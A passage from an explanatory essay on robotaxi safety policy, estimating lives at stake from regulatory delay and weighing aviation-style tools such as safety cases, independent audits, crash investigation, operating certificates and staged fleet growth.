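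Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes the moral case for early use in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). He objects that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026), Carney blames lawyers who profit from crashes for holding the cars back. But without regulation, fear of lawsuits is one of a company's main reasons to be careful, so anyone who wants fewer rules should hesitate to limit lawsuits too.

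The number of lives lost to a delay depends mostly on how much human driving the cars would replace. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. The figures in the table are based on the national death rate and the assumption that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human.

| Robotaxi miles a year | Deaths with human drivers | Lives saved if 10% safer | Lives saved if 80% safer |
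|---|---|---|---|
| 208 million (Waymo's pace) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 32 billion (1% of US driving) | 384 | 38 | 307 |
| 320 billion (10%) | 3,840 | 384 | 3,072 |

Stopping Waymo for a year at its present size would lead to about two more deaths if its cars are 80% less deadly than human drivers. If the pause also delayed all of its later growth by a year, the country would eventually lose a year of benefits at the largest scale, or about 3,000 lives if robotaxis ended up doing 10% of US driving. A short review therefore does little harm if a company can complete it while building more cars, but a review could do a great deal of harm if it leaves the company permanently a year behind.

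The risk from bad software grows with the fleet too. If robotaxis did 1% of US driving and an update made them twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about seven extra deaths a week until someone stopped them.

### Approval, safety cases and audits

Supporters of stricter oversight want companies to show that their cars are safe before the public bears the risk. In 2016 NHTSA raised the possibility of asking Congress for the power to approve self-driving cars in advance, with the FAA as a model.

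*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) argues that car regulators should learn from the history of cockpit automation before more people die. In the 1970s and early 1980s, aircraft designers automated as much as they could. Fatal accidents then led the airlines' trade association to set up a task force in 1989, which questioned whether maximum automation was always appropriate. Engineers call ignoring a defect until it kills someone "tombstone design."

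Their main concern is driver-assistance systems. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long, which is what Uber's safety driver in Tempe had to do. A car with no human driver avoids this problem, so the argument applies less directly to Waymo. But Waymo's cars still depend on people, such as the remote staff who advise them in unusual situations. The broader warning about tombstone design applies fully, because anyone planning a self-driving service could have foreseen that its cars would encounter school buses and fire engines.

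Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, favors safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He led the writing of UL 4600, a 2020 standard for safety cases. He argues that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough if a car drives negligently in some situations or shifts risk onto pedestrians. The school buses are a good example of a problem that an average can hide.

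Waymo already prepares a safety case before it releases software, and an outside auditor has reviewed its remote assistance, but no federal rule requires either. A company that judges its own safety case has the same conflict of interest Boeing had with the MAX. An independent auditor would help only if the regulator, not just the company, received the unfavorable findings.

Regulators could also test cars in a set of dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to drive hundreds of millions of miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) raises the questions of how much risk remains after a car passes such tests and how far unrealistic simulations distort the results. Answering either well requires comparing test results with crashes on real roads, so testing works best alongside good crash data.

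### What car regulators could borrow from aviation

Shared data would be the cheapest improvement. Companies already know how far their cars drive, and NHTSA could require them to report it by city, road type and software version. Collecting reports of close calls and traffic violations, as airlines do, would also help, because if one company's cars had trouble with school buses, the others could test theirs for the same problem. The current reports are poorly suited to this. Jang found that in at least 18% of crashes in which an airbag deployed, the company's written description didn't mention it. Teoh and colleagues had to read the descriptions one by one, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

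Independent investigation would also work well for self-driving cars. The cars record far more about a crash than a human driver could remember, and an investigator with no stake in the company would be less likely than the company to leave out something like a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. The NTSB could not examine every minor collision, but it could concentrate on deaths, serious injuries and failures that recur across a fleet.

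A federal operating certificate would suit robotaxis better than private cars, because a robotaxi company controls the maintenance, remote staff and software of its whole fleet. If certificates were required, NHTSA could suspend a dangerous service in every state at once, and no company could avoid a strict state's rules by moving elsewhere, as Uber did.

The FAA's slow approval of designs is the part of aviation regulation least suited to self-driving cars. The FAA took almost a decade to review the MAX 7, but a robotaxi company may need to correct its software within days. If every update needed federal approval, cars would keep driving with known faults while the regulator studied the fix. NHTSA could instead check a company's safety case and test results before its first driverless service, then require the company to try each major update on a few cars before sending it to the rest.

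The regulator could also use the certificate to limit how fast a new company grows, as the FAA did with ValuJet after its crash. A robotaxi company might start with 100 cars and get permission for more as its injury record improved. At 50,000 miles a year each, those cars would drive 5 million miles in the first year, enough to reveal an injury rate much higher than human drivers'. A company as safe as Waymo could expand quickly, and the regulator would find out about a dangerous one while it was still small.
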